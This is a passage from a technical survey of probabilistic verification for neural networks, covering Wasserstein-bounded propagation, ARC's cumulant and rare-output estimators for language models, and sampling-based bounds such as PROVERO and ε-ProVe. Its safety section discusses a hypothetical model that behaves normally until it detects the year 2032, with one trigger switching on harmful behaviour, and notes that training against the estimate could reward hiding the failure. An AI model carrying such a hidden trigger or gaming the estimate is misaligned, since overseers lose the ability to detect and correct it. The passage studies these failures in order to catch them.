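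A Gaussian approximation can greatly underestimate the probability of rare failures, because they hardly affect the mean and variance. Suppose a network's output is 1 for nearly all inputs but −1 with probability 0.001. The mean is 0.998 and the standard deviation 0.063, so the threshold 0 is almost 16 standard deviations below the mean. With these exact moments, the Gaussian estimate of the probability of a negative output is below 10⁻⁵⁵, while Cantelli's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.004.

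## Approximations with a proven distance to the true output distribution

Some methods approximate the output distribution with finitely many points or a mixture of Gaussians, and give a proven upper limit on the distance between this approximation and the true distribution. That limit also gives guaranteed bounds on the violation probability p, although they are very loose when violations are rare. Moment matching gives no usable limit on the error in p.

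### The Wasserstein distance

These methods measure the error by the Wasserstein distance. If we picture two distributions as two piles of sand, each with mass 1, this distance is roughly how far the sand has to move on average to turn one pile into the other in the cheapest way. For distributions P and Q and any k ≥ 1,

Wₖ(P, Q) = (inf E[‖X − Y‖ᵏ])^(1/k),

where the infimum is over all pairs (X, Y) in which X has distribution P and Y has distribution Q. Most of the results below use W₂, which penalises long moves more than W₁ does.

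The Wasserstein distance is more useful here than the total variation distance because it shrinks as the approximation's points become denser. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) defines the total variation distance as the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event, so a limit on it would directly limit the error in p. But a continuous distribution gives probability 0 to any finite set of points, so its total variation distance from a distribution on finitely many points is 1, however many points we use.

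Two distributions can have a small Wasserstein distance and still assign very different probabilities to the same event. For example, if one output is always 0.001 and another is always −0.001, the distance is only 0.002, but the property f ≥ 0 holds with probability 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

### From input points to output points

We replace the input distribution with a set of points and give each point the probability of all inputs that are closer to it than to any other point. Sending every input to its nearest point minimizes the mean squared distance moved, so W₂ between the original and simplified distributions is the root-mean-square distance between an input and its nearest point. Running the network once on each point gives the exact output distribution for the simplified input.

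To bound the error at the output, we need a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that two outputs are never more than L times as far apart as their inputs. A function with Lipschitz constant L multiplies the Wasserstein distance by at most L. Liu and Wang (2022), in *Wasserstein convergence rates in the invariance principle for deterministic dynamical systems*, prove this by taking the cheapest pairing of inputs and applying the function to both members of each pair. For a ReLU network, one valid L is the product of the spectral norms of its weight matrices. (The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector.)

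In the running example, f = 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs uniform on [−1, 1]. Both weight matrices have norm √2, so L = 2. If we divide the input square into 100 × 100 cells and use their centres as points, the root-mean-square distance from an input to its cell's centre is 0.0082. W₂ at the output is therefore at most 0.0163.

### From a distance to a violation probability

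Let P be the true output distribution, Q its approximation, U the set of violating outputs, and Uᵣ the set of outputs within a distance r of U. Then, for any r > 0,

P(U) ≤ Q(Uᵣ) + (Wₖ/r)ᵏ.

Liu and Wang give a short proof as a step towards another result. The proof pairs X from P with Y from Q so that the expected k-th power of their distance is as small as possible. If X lies in U, then either Y lies within r of U, or X and Y are at least r apart. By Markov's inequality, the second case has probability at most (Wₖ/r)ᵏ. This gives an upper bound on P(U), and the same argument with P and Q exchanged gives a lower bound.

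For W₂ = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the added term is 0.01. In the running example, W₂ = 0.0163, and the same r gives an added term of 0.027. The points give outputs below 0.1 a total probability of 0.346, so p ≤ 0.372. They give outputs below −0.1 a total probability of 0.271, so p ≥ 0.244. The true value of p is 0.3125.

Because Q consists of points, we can also compute the exact worst case over all distributions within the given distance. The algorithm in *Learn-To-Propagate* (Figueiredo, Jungers and colleagues, 2026) sorts the points by their distance to U and moves the nearest mass into U first, until it has used up the allowed distance. This lowers the upper bound in the example to 0.361.

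Most of the remaining slack comes from summarising the error in a single number, W₂. Because W₂ is an average, a bound based on it must allow for a few inputs having moved much further. In the example, no input is more than 0.0141 from the centre of its cell, so moving it there changes f by at most 0.0283. Combining this limit with the same 10,000 network runs proves that p lies between 0.300 and 0.325. This direct argument works only for bounded cells, so a Gaussian input would first have to be truncated.

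For rare violations, the added term is far too large. To prove p ≤ 10⁻⁶ with r = 0.1, W₂ must be below 0.0001, a hundred times smaller than the 0.01 above. This takes about 100 times as many points along each input dimension, or 10¹⁰ times as many in total for five inputs. A different formula based only on W₂ would not fix this. Suppose one output is always 0.1, and another is 0.1 with probability 0.99 and just below 0 otherwise. Their violation probabilities are 0 and 0.01, but the W₂ distance between them is only about 0.01, so a W₂ bound of that size can't rule out a violation probability of 0.01.

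### Networks with random weights

Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2024), in *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes*, developed a scheme of this kind for networks whose weights are random and whose input is fixed. They mainly treat Gaussian weights that are independent from one layer to the next. The first layer's preactivations are then Gaussian, and the scheme repeats four steps:

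1. Replace the distribution of the preactivations with points. For each Gaussian, the points form a grid along the main axes of its covariance, so their probabilities and the resulting error have closed formulas.
2. Apply the activation function to each point, which is exact.
3. Apply the next layer. Its random weights turn each point into a Gaussian, so the result is a mixture of Gaussians with one component per point.
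4. Compress the mixture by grouping similar components and using moment matching to replace each group with a single Gaussian.

Steps 1 and 4 introduce errors. By the triangle inequality, these errors add to the error e from earlier layers, and the next layer then multiplies the total by at most its Lipschitz constant L:

new error ≤ L × (e + discretisation error + compression error).

For random weights, L contains the root-mean-square norm of the weight matrix. In one worked example, a network has two hidden layers with one neuron each, and the constants are 0.5 and 0.41. The first discretisation uses five points and has an error of 0.23. Compressing five components to three adds 0.02, and the second discretisation adds at most 0.22. The final error is therefore at most 0.41 × (0.5 × 0.23 + 0.02 + 0.22), or about 0.15. Adams and colleagues report a bound of 0.12.

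The scheme also covers random inputs. If the input is Gaussian and the weights are fixed, the first preactivations are again Gaussian, and the scheme can start in the same way. The later steps are simpler because fixed weights map each point to another point, so there is no mixture to rebuild. All of the error comes from the first discretisation, as in the running example. *discretize_distributions* (2025) is a Python tool for this first step that replaces Gaussian mixtures with points and certifies the Wasserstein error.

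The next table compares the proven bounds with distances that Adams and colleagues measured by sampling. All values are averages over 100 test inputs, divided by the root-mean-square size of the approximate output. On this scale, a network that always outputs 0 would be at distance 1 from the approximation. The first six networks have Gaussian weights in layers of 128 neurons. For CIFAR-10, these layers follow fixed convolutional layers. The last two networks have layers of 64 neurons and use dropout, which switches neurons off at random.

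| Data | Hidden layers with random weights | Measured | Proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 0.0006 | 0.053 |
| MNIST | 2 | 0.0013 | 0.449 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.070 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | 0.028 | 1.455 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.006 | 0.577 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 0.049 | 2.357 |
| MNIST, dropout | 1 | 0.275 | 0.944 |
| MNIST, dropout | 2 | 0.419 | 1.376 |

On MNIST with Gaussian weights, the proven bound is about 90 times the measured distance with one hidden layer and 350 times with two. The true ratios may be larger, because distances measured between random samples tend to be too large. The bounds are loose because they use each layer's Lipschitz constant, which is the most that the layer can stretch an error. An error from an early layer passes through all later layers, so their constants multiply. Several bounds exceed 1, so they can't rule out a network that always outputs 0.

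Allowing more mixture components makes almost no difference to the bound for most of the networks with Gaussian weights. For the two-layer MNIST network, the bound is 0.450 with one component and 0.449 without compression. The number of components matters much more with dropout, where the outputs form many separate clusters. For the one-layer dropout network, the bound falls from 0.94 with ten components to 0.74 with 100 and 0.36 with 10,000.

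More points also tighten the bound. Halving the discretisation error takes roughly twice as many points per dimension, so the total can grow exponentially with the number of neurons in a layer. Adams and colleagues found that most of the variance is concentrated in a few neurons, which keeps the grids much smaller in practice. They report using ten points for the results in the table and 100 for the compression tests, but the bounds for nine networks are identical in both, so it is unclear how many points the published bounds required.

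### Local slopes for random inputs

A single Lipschitz constant is wasteful if the function is steep only in a few places. Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance*, therefore use separate constants for each point c. Their method applies to random inputs and to any function that is Lipschitz on each of several pieces. For each c, it finds numbers α and β with

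‖f(x) − f(c)‖² ≤ α‖x − c‖² + β.

If the analyst knows the input distribution exactly, this needs to hold only for inputs x in the region that belongs to c. Averaging the right-hand side over all inputs then gives a bound on W₂². In the running example, f has slope 2 on a quarter of the square, √2 on half of it, and 0 on the rest. Using these local slopes lowers the bound on W₂ from 0.0163 to about 0.012.

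The method also works if the analyst knows only that the input distribution lies within a Wasserstein distance θ of a given one. In that case, mass may have moved between regions, so the inequality must hold for all inputs, and the largest α applies everywhere:

W₂² ≤ α_max(θ + d)² + average of β,

where d is the discretisation error. The algorithm computes possible values of α and β for each point with the linear bound propagation that worst-case verifiers use. At first it sets every β to 0. It then takes the point with the largest α, replaces that α with 0, and sets β to the largest possible squared change in the output. It continues with the next point for as long as the bound keeps falling. This helps most when the output is bounded and the points with a large α have little probability.

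The tests included no trained networks, so they give little evidence about them. For linear functions with clipped outputs, 1,000 points gave a bound of 0.0087 with one input and 0.21 with four, compared with 0.62 for a uniform grid with four. The largest test was a neural network layer with ten inputs, but its weight matrix is diagonal, so the inputs do not interact. With the chosen input distribution, no preactivation has a standard deviation above 0.04.

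### Errors over repeated steps

Figueiredo and colleagues also apply the method to systems that evolve in steps, where each step takes the previous step's output and fresh noise as input. If each step adds a discretisation error of at most ε, the error bound changes from θ to at most L(θ + ε) in one step. Over many steps, it settles at or below εL/(1 − L) if L < 1, but can grow exponentially if L > 1. The table shows the W₂ distances after 50 steps, with 100 points per step.

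| System | Measured | Proven, local constants | Proven, single constant L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network layer, 3 neurons | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.356 |
| Four water tanks (linear) | 0.077 | 0.479 | 0.479 |
| Mountain Car (a car in a valley) | 0.068 | 3.18 | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |

For Mountain Car, the local constants keep the bound from exploding, but it is still uninformative. This is because the model clips the car's state to a square of side 1.7 before adding noise, which already limits the distance between the two distributions to about 2.6.

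The bound of 0.160 for the neural network layer is informative as a distance, but it is too large to be useful for bounding a violation probability. To make the added term 0.01, r would have to be 1.6, which is almost the diagonal (1.73) of the cube that contains all outputs of the three sigmoid neurons. The measured distance of 0.010 would need only r = 0.1, but it is an estimate.

The 2026 planning method of Figueiredo and colleagues deals with this growth by relearning the distribution from new samples at selected steps. In one benchmark, a neural network model of a tractor with a trailer, L = 1.21 and a plan takes about 90 steps, so the error could grow by a factor of about 3 × 10⁷ without new samples. The planner succeeded on all five benchmarks with new samples and failed on all five without them. Because the method learns from samples, its guarantees hold only at a chosen confidence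 level.

Another remedy is to replace the worst-case constant with an average. *Wasserstein Stability of Contracting Flows* (Baheri, 2026) does this for continuous-time systems whose trajectories converge. The average weights the local convergence rate by how far the mass has to move, and it gives a tighter bound for every nonlinear system of this kind.

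## Estimating average and rare outputs from activation distributions

A proven error limit can be hundreds of times larger than the measured error, and it gives little information about rare violations. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, develops methods that don't guarantee an error limit but aim to be more accurate than random sampling for the same amount of computation. These methods estimate a network's average output, or the probability of a very rare output, from its weights and a simplified description of its activations (the values its neurons take on random inputs).

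The work builds on the presumption of independence, which Paul Christiano and colleagues set out in 2022. It means treating quantities as independent until there is a reason to think otherwise, then correcting the estimate. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an output that is catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, each with probability one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Observing one would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but a few million runs are enough to roughly estimate each condition's probability, and therefore their product.

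### Passing cumulants from layer to layer

In their May 2026 paper, Wu and colleagues study fully connected networks with L hidden layers of n neurons each. The inputs are independent standard Gaussians, and the weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The task is to estimate the mean of each output over the random inputs, given a fixed set of weights.

Moment matching passes only means and covariances from layer to layer. Wu and colleagues also pass on higher cumulants. A layer's first-order cumulants are its means, and its second-order cumulants are its covariances. Cumulants of order three and above are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far the layer's distribution is from Gaussian. For a single variable, the third cumulant is the average cubed deviation from the mean. It is 0 for a standard normal variable and 0.326 after a ReLU.

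The user chooses the highest order K to track. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Start from the input, whose covariance matrix is the identity and whose other cumulants are all 0.
2. At each weight matrix W, transform the cumulants exactly. For example, the new third-order cumulant of neurons i, j and k is the sum of WᵢₐWⱼᵦWₖ꜀κₐᵦ꜀ over all a, b and c.
3. At each activation function, write the function as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are suited to Gaussian variables. This gives the new cumulants as a series in the old ones, and the method keeps only some of its terms.
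4. At the output, return the means.

Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* calls this type of method a "deduction–projection estimator". The estimator alternates between an exact step and a simplification that stops the description from growing.

In a random network of large width n, the covariance of two different neurons is typically around 1/√n, so the method can drop terms containing its higher powers. The variance of a single neuron doesn't shrink with the width, so a series in the variance can't be cut short in the same way. Wu and colleagues therefore expand powers of the activation function separately to handle terms in which the same neuron appears repeatedly. For K = 2, this amounts to using the exact Gaussian formula for each variance and only the first term of Wright and colleagues' series for each covariance. At width 256, a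 typical correlation is about 1/16, and for standard normal preactivations the second term would add only about 2% to the covariance.

For odd K, the method also keeps one number from order K + 1, which for K = 1 is the layer's total variance. When Wu and colleagues removed both adjustments, the error no longer shrank as the layers got wider, and the method did worse than sampling.

### Error and computation

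The mean squared error of Wu and colleagues' method shrinks like 1/nᴷ as the network's width n grows. To reach a mean squared error of ε², sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each, or n²/ε² in total. Wu and colleagues prove that their basic method needs at most this many operations, up to a constant factor. A second version stores the higher cumulants in a compact, factorised form and needs only n/ε² operations if ε² is at most about 1/n².

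The theorems hold for a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and widths that tend to infinity, and the error is an average over the random weights. They therefore give no bound for any particular network.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks of realistic size, comparing its estimates with reference values from 17 billion random inputs. At width 256, the factorised versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, sampling was often faster, because much of the cumulant program is unoptimised Python.

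Depth is a problem because each layer adds to the error. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error grows like (L/n)ᴷ, whereas the error of sampling doesn't increase with depth. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a contest that ARC opened to improve on the method. The first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. According to a contestant's survey, *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), the leading published entries relied on sampling, but spread the inputs evenly over all directions instead of drawing them independently.

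One entry in the survey improved the cumulant method by compressing the fourth-order cumulants. This cut the error by 77% compared with K = 3, but the error was still about eight times that of the evenly spread samples. The entry used only about 0.5 billion counted operations out of a budget of 272 billion. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second phase used 16 layers of 1,024 neurons. This makes L/n eight times smaller, which should favour cumulants.

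### Rare events and training in the random-network setting

To test the method on rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a step that equals 1 if the preactivation exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. With K = 3, width 256 and four hidden layers, the method used about as many operations as 5,695 random runs. Its relative error stayed below 30% for probabilities of about two in a million, 100 times smaller than 1/5,695. It remained the best method tested down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/5,695. Below that, no method was much better than estimating zero.

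The third cumulant matters much more in the tail than near the mean. For a preactivation with mean 0, variance 1 and third cumulant κ, the Gaussian approximation gives a probability of 0.00135 of exceeding 3, and the third-order correction adds 0.0059κ. A κ of 0.1 raises the estimate by 44%, and a κ below −0.23 makes the estimated probability negative. The correction grows relative to the Gaussian term further out in the tail, so the higher-order terms that the method drops also matter more there.

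The estimates are differentiable functions of the weights, so one can also train a network on them. Wu and colleagues tried this with distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher". The teacher had random weights and four hidden layers of 16 neurons, and the student had four hidden layers of eight. The student learned from cumulant estimates with K = 2, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the loss from random inputs. The latter used 36 random inputs per step, so that both methods required equal computation.

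Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, errors from random inputs tend to cancel out over many steps, while the cumulant estimate has a systematic error that can persist. Second, the method has good guarantees only for random networks, and training makes the student less random. They ultimately hope to train a network to avoid a dangerous event that never occurs in its training samples. The distillation test contained no such event, so it shows only that training on these estimates is possible.

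Trained networks are the main obstacle. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains that specific higher-order dependencies can become much more important during training, so an estimator would have to track them. ARC suspects that the estimator could work with "advice" about which dependencies to track, updated at every training step, but has not yet shown how to produce this advice.

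ARC's broader conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that a mechanistic estimator, which reasons from a network's structure, can always do at least as well as random sampling. For trained networks, the estimator may also need information about how training selected the weights. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) investigated whether mechanistic estimators can always do strictly better than sampling. They found estimators that do so for several problems, including estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. But an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim, which Hilton and colleagues verified with the proof checker Lean. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, which would be hard to settle anyway because "mechanistic" is defined only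 informally.

### Rare outputs of language models

ARC has also studied trained networks, though without proving anything about the error. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimate how often a language model's top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) is a particular token. They used three small transformers with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions that draw each token independently, such as random English words or fragments of Python code.

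The target tokens had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method had a budget of about 65,536 model runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once. The reference values came from 4.3 billion runs per model and distribution. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ would appear only about four times in that many runs, so the rarest reference values are uncertain by about 50%.

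Two of the methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a distribution q that makes the target token more likely than the original distribution p does, and correct for this by weighting each success:

P(target) = average under q of [p(x)/q(x) if the model outputs the target, and 0 otherwise].

The simpler version chooses each input token independently and favours tokens that raise the target's score according to the model's gradients. The other version takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can also find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together. It proposes these changes by following a method for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

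Quadratic logit decomposition doesn't need to find an input that produces the target. It works on the model's final activations, a vector of 512 numbers from which the model computes the score of every token:

1. Record this vector for n random inputs, and rescale the vectors so that their components are uncorrelated and have variance 1.
2. Find the shortest vector in the rescaled space that would make the model output the target token.
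3. Split each recorded vector into a part a along this direction and a remainder b.
4. Combine every a with every b, and return the fraction of the n² combinations that produce the target.

Recombining the values of a and b from 65,536 runs gives 4.3 billion combinations, which can be counted by sorting instead of checking each one. The gain is largest if a and b contribute equally to the rare output. If the output depends on only one of them, recombination adds no information.

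The combinations follow the true distribution only if a and b are independent, but the rescaling just makes them uncorrelated. In the running example, f = 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the two preactivations are uncorrelated but not independent. Taking each preactivation from a different input gives f < −0.9 a probability of 0.052, twice the true value of 0.026, and gives f < −1 a probability of 0.042, although f is never below −1.

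Wu and Hilton measured errors with the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is now the true probability and q the estimate. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero would have an infinite loss, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. The table gives the average loss over the eight input distributions.

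| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Gaussian fitted to the score difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

Importance sampling did best on average, and the Gaussian fit was barely better than a constant. Even the best methods were rough, since a loss of 1.5 corresponds to an estimate about four times too low or eleven times too high. With many more samples, quadratic logit decomposition improved but levelled off at a higher loss than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton conclude that the independence assumption limits the decomposition.

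Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this assumption mainly leads to overestimates. They also object to the adjustment formula because fitting it requires the probabilities that a user wants to know. Their method fits a heavier-tailed distribution to the activations, approaches the rare event in stages, and multiplies the stages' conditional probabilities. With a loss that treats errors in both directions about equally, it beat quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. With a loss that penalizes underestimates heavily, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate. The staged method still depends on how well the fitted distribution matches the true one.

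More recent work considers longer outputs, where the model samples its tokens at random. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use the model's internal activations to identify partial outputs that seem more likely to end in the rare event, and repeatedly shift the sampling budget towards them. They tested the method on small models and modern large ones. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also studies rare outputs, for a single fixed input, which separates the problem of finding them from the choice of an input distribution.

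### Failures that no sample contains

The safety argument for this research is that some failures are too rare to appear in testing. A model may handle far more inputs after release than during training, and the inputs may change so that a rare failure becomes common. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

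Wu and Hilton propose estimating the probability of a catastrophic output over an input distribution broad enough to give some probability to every situation the model might meet. Developers could then train the model to lower this estimate. If the estimate came from importance sampling, this would be ordinary adversarial training, which works only if someone can find an input that triggers the failure. An estimate based on activations might not need such an input. Wu and Hilton compare this to the hash function SHA-256. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output, but treating the outputs as random still gives a good estimate of that output's probability. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes the hoped-for process of detecting structure as training adds it to the model, using that structure to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure,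 and training the model to reduce the estimate.

However, cryptographers designed SHA-256 so that its outputs look random, and we have no such assurance for a trained network. The presumption of independence may fail on exactly the inputs that cause the rare event. Suppose that, in the example with three conditions, one input in a billion contains a trigger that makes all three true. The probability of a catastrophe is then about 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate. The trigger raises the probability of each condition by only about 0.1%, and three million random inputs would have only a 0.3% chance of containing it, so sampling would almost certainly not reveal the dependence. A model whose harmful behaviour starts in the year 2032 could have this structure, with one trigger switching on every part of that behaviour.

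ARC proposes that the estimator use the training history to help find such a trigger in the network's structure, and then correct for it. This depends on the advice that ARC does not yet know how to produce. Until it does, training a model to lower the estimate is also risky, because it rewards changes that make the estimate too low as well as changes that make the failure rarer.

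## Bounds that rest on random samples

The simplest way to bound a violation probability p is to draw inputs from the input distribution, run the network on each, and count the violations. This requires no propagation, and it is the baseline for every propagation method.

### How many samples a bound needs

Suppose that k of N independent random inputs violate the property. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to a variable that is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, gives

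P(|k/N − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nt²).

For an error of at most 0.01 with 99.99% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.0001. This requires N = ln(20,000)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 50,000 samples. N does not depend on the number of inputs or the size of the network, but making the error ten times smaller requires 100 times as many samples.

Hoeffding's inequality requires far more samples than necessary when violations are rare. Using it to show that p is at most 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence would take 1.5 trillion samples, even if none of them violated the property. A direct calculation shows that about 3 million samples without a violation are enough. If p were above 10⁻⁶, the probability that N samples contain no violation would be below (1 − 10⁻⁶)ᴺ, which falls to about 0.05 at N = ln(20)/10⁻⁶.

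A network can meet the requirement and still fail this test. If p is half of 10⁻⁶, 3 million samples will contain no violations only 22% of the time. The analyst can't discard a failed batch and draw a new one, because anyone who repeats the test often enough will eventually certify a bad network. The analyst must choose the acceptance rule before sampling. For example, accepting at most one violation in 4.75 million samples gives the same guarantee.

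### Testing a threshold

Often we only need to know whether p is below some threshold θ, and checking this can take far fewer samples than estimating p. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua et al., 2020) presents PROVERO, a tool for this check. The user chooses θ, a tolerance η and an error rate δ. If p ≤ θ, PROVERO returns "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ, and if p > θ + η, it returns "no" with probability at least 1 − δ. In between, either answer is acceptable.

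PROVERO first tests whether p is far below θ or far above θ + η, which takes few samples, and stops if the answer is clear. Otherwise it halves the distance to the threshold and tests again. The last test compares θ directly with θ + η. Each test gets an equal share of δ, so the total error rate stays below δ. For θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the paper's baseline, which estimates p to within η/2, takes 55 million samples, while PROVERO takes 4,246 if p is 0.3.

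Baluta and colleagues ran PROVERO on 38 image classifiers with up to 50 million hidden units to assess what share of the images near a given image each network misclassifies. It reached a verdict in more than 95% of cases. The worst-case verifier ERAN timed out on the five largest networks, while PROVERO finished within 2,000 seconds per image. However, a "yes" from PROVERO is a weaker guarantee than one from ERAN, because with θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001 it rules out only violation probabilities above 0.0011.

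In that setting, PROVERO used 687 times fewer samples than the baseline, but early stopping contributed little. By the paper's formulas, a run that goes through every test takes about 83,100 samples, and the median run took 83,121. The reduction comes mainly from inequalities that use the small variance of rare events, which the baseline ignores. A simpler test, based on an exact binomial calculation, meets the same two error limits with only 10,600 samples by answering "yes" if at most four are violations.

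### Regions that are probably safe

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) combines sampling with splitting boxes of inputs to find where violations lie, not just how many there are. The method, ε-ProVe, runs the network on 3,500 random inputs from a box. If all the outputs are safe, it adds the box to the safe list, and if all are violations, it discards the box. Otherwise it halves the box and repeats the test on each half, down to a minimum size ε.

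The guarantee uses the same zero-violation argument. If more than 0.5% of a box violated the property, 3,500 samples would all be safe with probability below 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, or 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. The overall confidence is 99.9% that no box on the list has more than 0.5% violations. The paper's proof counts only the boxes on the final list, but every test could wrongly pass a box with too many violations. With 3,500 samples per box, about 41,000 boxes can be tested before the confidence drops below 99.9%.

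| Network | Inputs | Boxes | Safe share in boxes | Time | Reference value | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network | 2 | 335 | 78.50% | 0.4 s | 79.1% (exact) | 234 min |
| Robot navigation | 22 | 545 | 64.72% | 60.6 s | 67.59% (sampled) | 0.6 s |
| ACAS Xu N₂,₁, φ₂ | 5 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 26.9 s | 99.25% (sampled) | 0.6 s |

The sampled reference values come from a million random inputs. If the aim is only to bound p, plain sampling is better than using the boxes. On the ACAS Xu network, the boxes give p ≤ 3.0%, since up to 0.5% of their contents may be violations. The million samples give p ≤ 0.95% with the same confidence in much less time. The boxes are useful because engineers could use their known positions to restrict or retrain the network.

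Marzari and colleagues also prove that the boxes cover at least a certain share of the safe inputs, but this guarantee weakens quickly as the number of input dimensions grows. If the safe region consists of boxes whose sides are at least 10ε, the guaranteed share is 0.8ᵈ for d dimensions, which is 33% for five dimensions and below 1% for 22. In practice, ε-ProVe found about 96% of the safe inputs of the navigation network.

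Halving boxes is a poor way to follow an irregular boundary. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) introduces RF-ProVe, which chooses the regions with a random forest, a collection of decision trees with some randomness in how each is built. The trees provide candidate regions where the property seems to hold, and further sampling refines them. The method has statistical guarantees for the purity of each region and for the share of the target set that the regions cover together. Li and colleagues also find regions with a tree fitted to samples, but they check each one with CROWN.

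### Samples inside bound propagation

Some hybrids use samples to tighten the bounds themselves. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* presents PT-LiRPA, which computes linear bounds from the preactivation ranges observed on random inputs, optionally widened by a correction. Sampling helps mainly in deeper layers, where the guaranteed ranges are loose. In the first hidden layer, interval bounds are already exact for a box of inputs, so sampled ranges can only be too narrow.

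The toy network from the first section has a true minimum of −33, and CROWN gives a lower bound of −42. With ranges estimated from 10,000 samples, the bound becomes −34.4, or −34.9 with the correction. Both happen to be valid. Sampling the output directly is riskier. Even after the correction, the estimated maximum is 18.83, below the true maximum of 18.89.

The next table shows the noise range ε that each method certified, averaged over ten images per network. Randomised smoothing certifies a different classifier, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image.

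| Network | CROWN | PROVEN | Randomised smoothing | PT-LiRPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024, ReLU | 0.0357 | 0.0556 | 0.0461 | 0.0558 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024, ReLU | 0.0311 | 0.0352 | 0.0345 | 0.0665 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024, sigmoid | 0.0198 | 0.0217 | 0.0244 | 0.0551 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048, ReLU | 0.00241 | 0.00264 | 0.00778 | 0.00874 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024, ReLU | 0.00198 | 0.00209 | 0.00626 | 0.00471 |

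The 3.31-fold gain over PROVEN comes from the five-layer CIFAR-10 network. The largest gain over randomised smoothing is 2.26-fold, on the sigmoid network, but smoothing did better on the seven-layer network. The PROVEN figures come from the 2019 paper because PROVEN's code was unavailable, so the images may differ. CROWN's radii for the four ReLU networks are 5% to 30% larger here than in that paper, which suggests that the new images were easier.

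PT-LiRPA has two guarantees. The weaker one is that, with a chosen confidence, the linear bounds hold on at least a chosen fraction of the region, such as 99.9%. Plain sampling gives nearly as much information about p. If 4,603 random inputs contain no violation, then with 99% confidence, at most 0.1% of the region violates the property.

The stronger guarantee covers every input in the region. It relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample. PT-LiRPA extends each observed range downwards by

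(Y₂ − Y₁)/((1 − q)⁻ᵃ − 1),

where Y₁ and Y₂ are the two smallest observed values, q is the allowed error rate, and a describes the tail of the distribution and is estimated from the sample. The upper end gets a similar correction. For a network with m neurons, all ranges are then correct with probability at least 1 − 2mq, provided that the sample is large enough for the theory to apply.

That condition is doubtful for images. Suppose a neuron sums 784 pixels with equal weights, and each pixel has independent uniform noise. The preactivation is largest when every pixel takes its most extreme value at once. The largest preactivation among 350,000 random samples, the number used in these experiments, is typically only a tenth of the way from the mean to this maximum. The correction must supply the other nine tenths, based on a sample with no values near the maximum.

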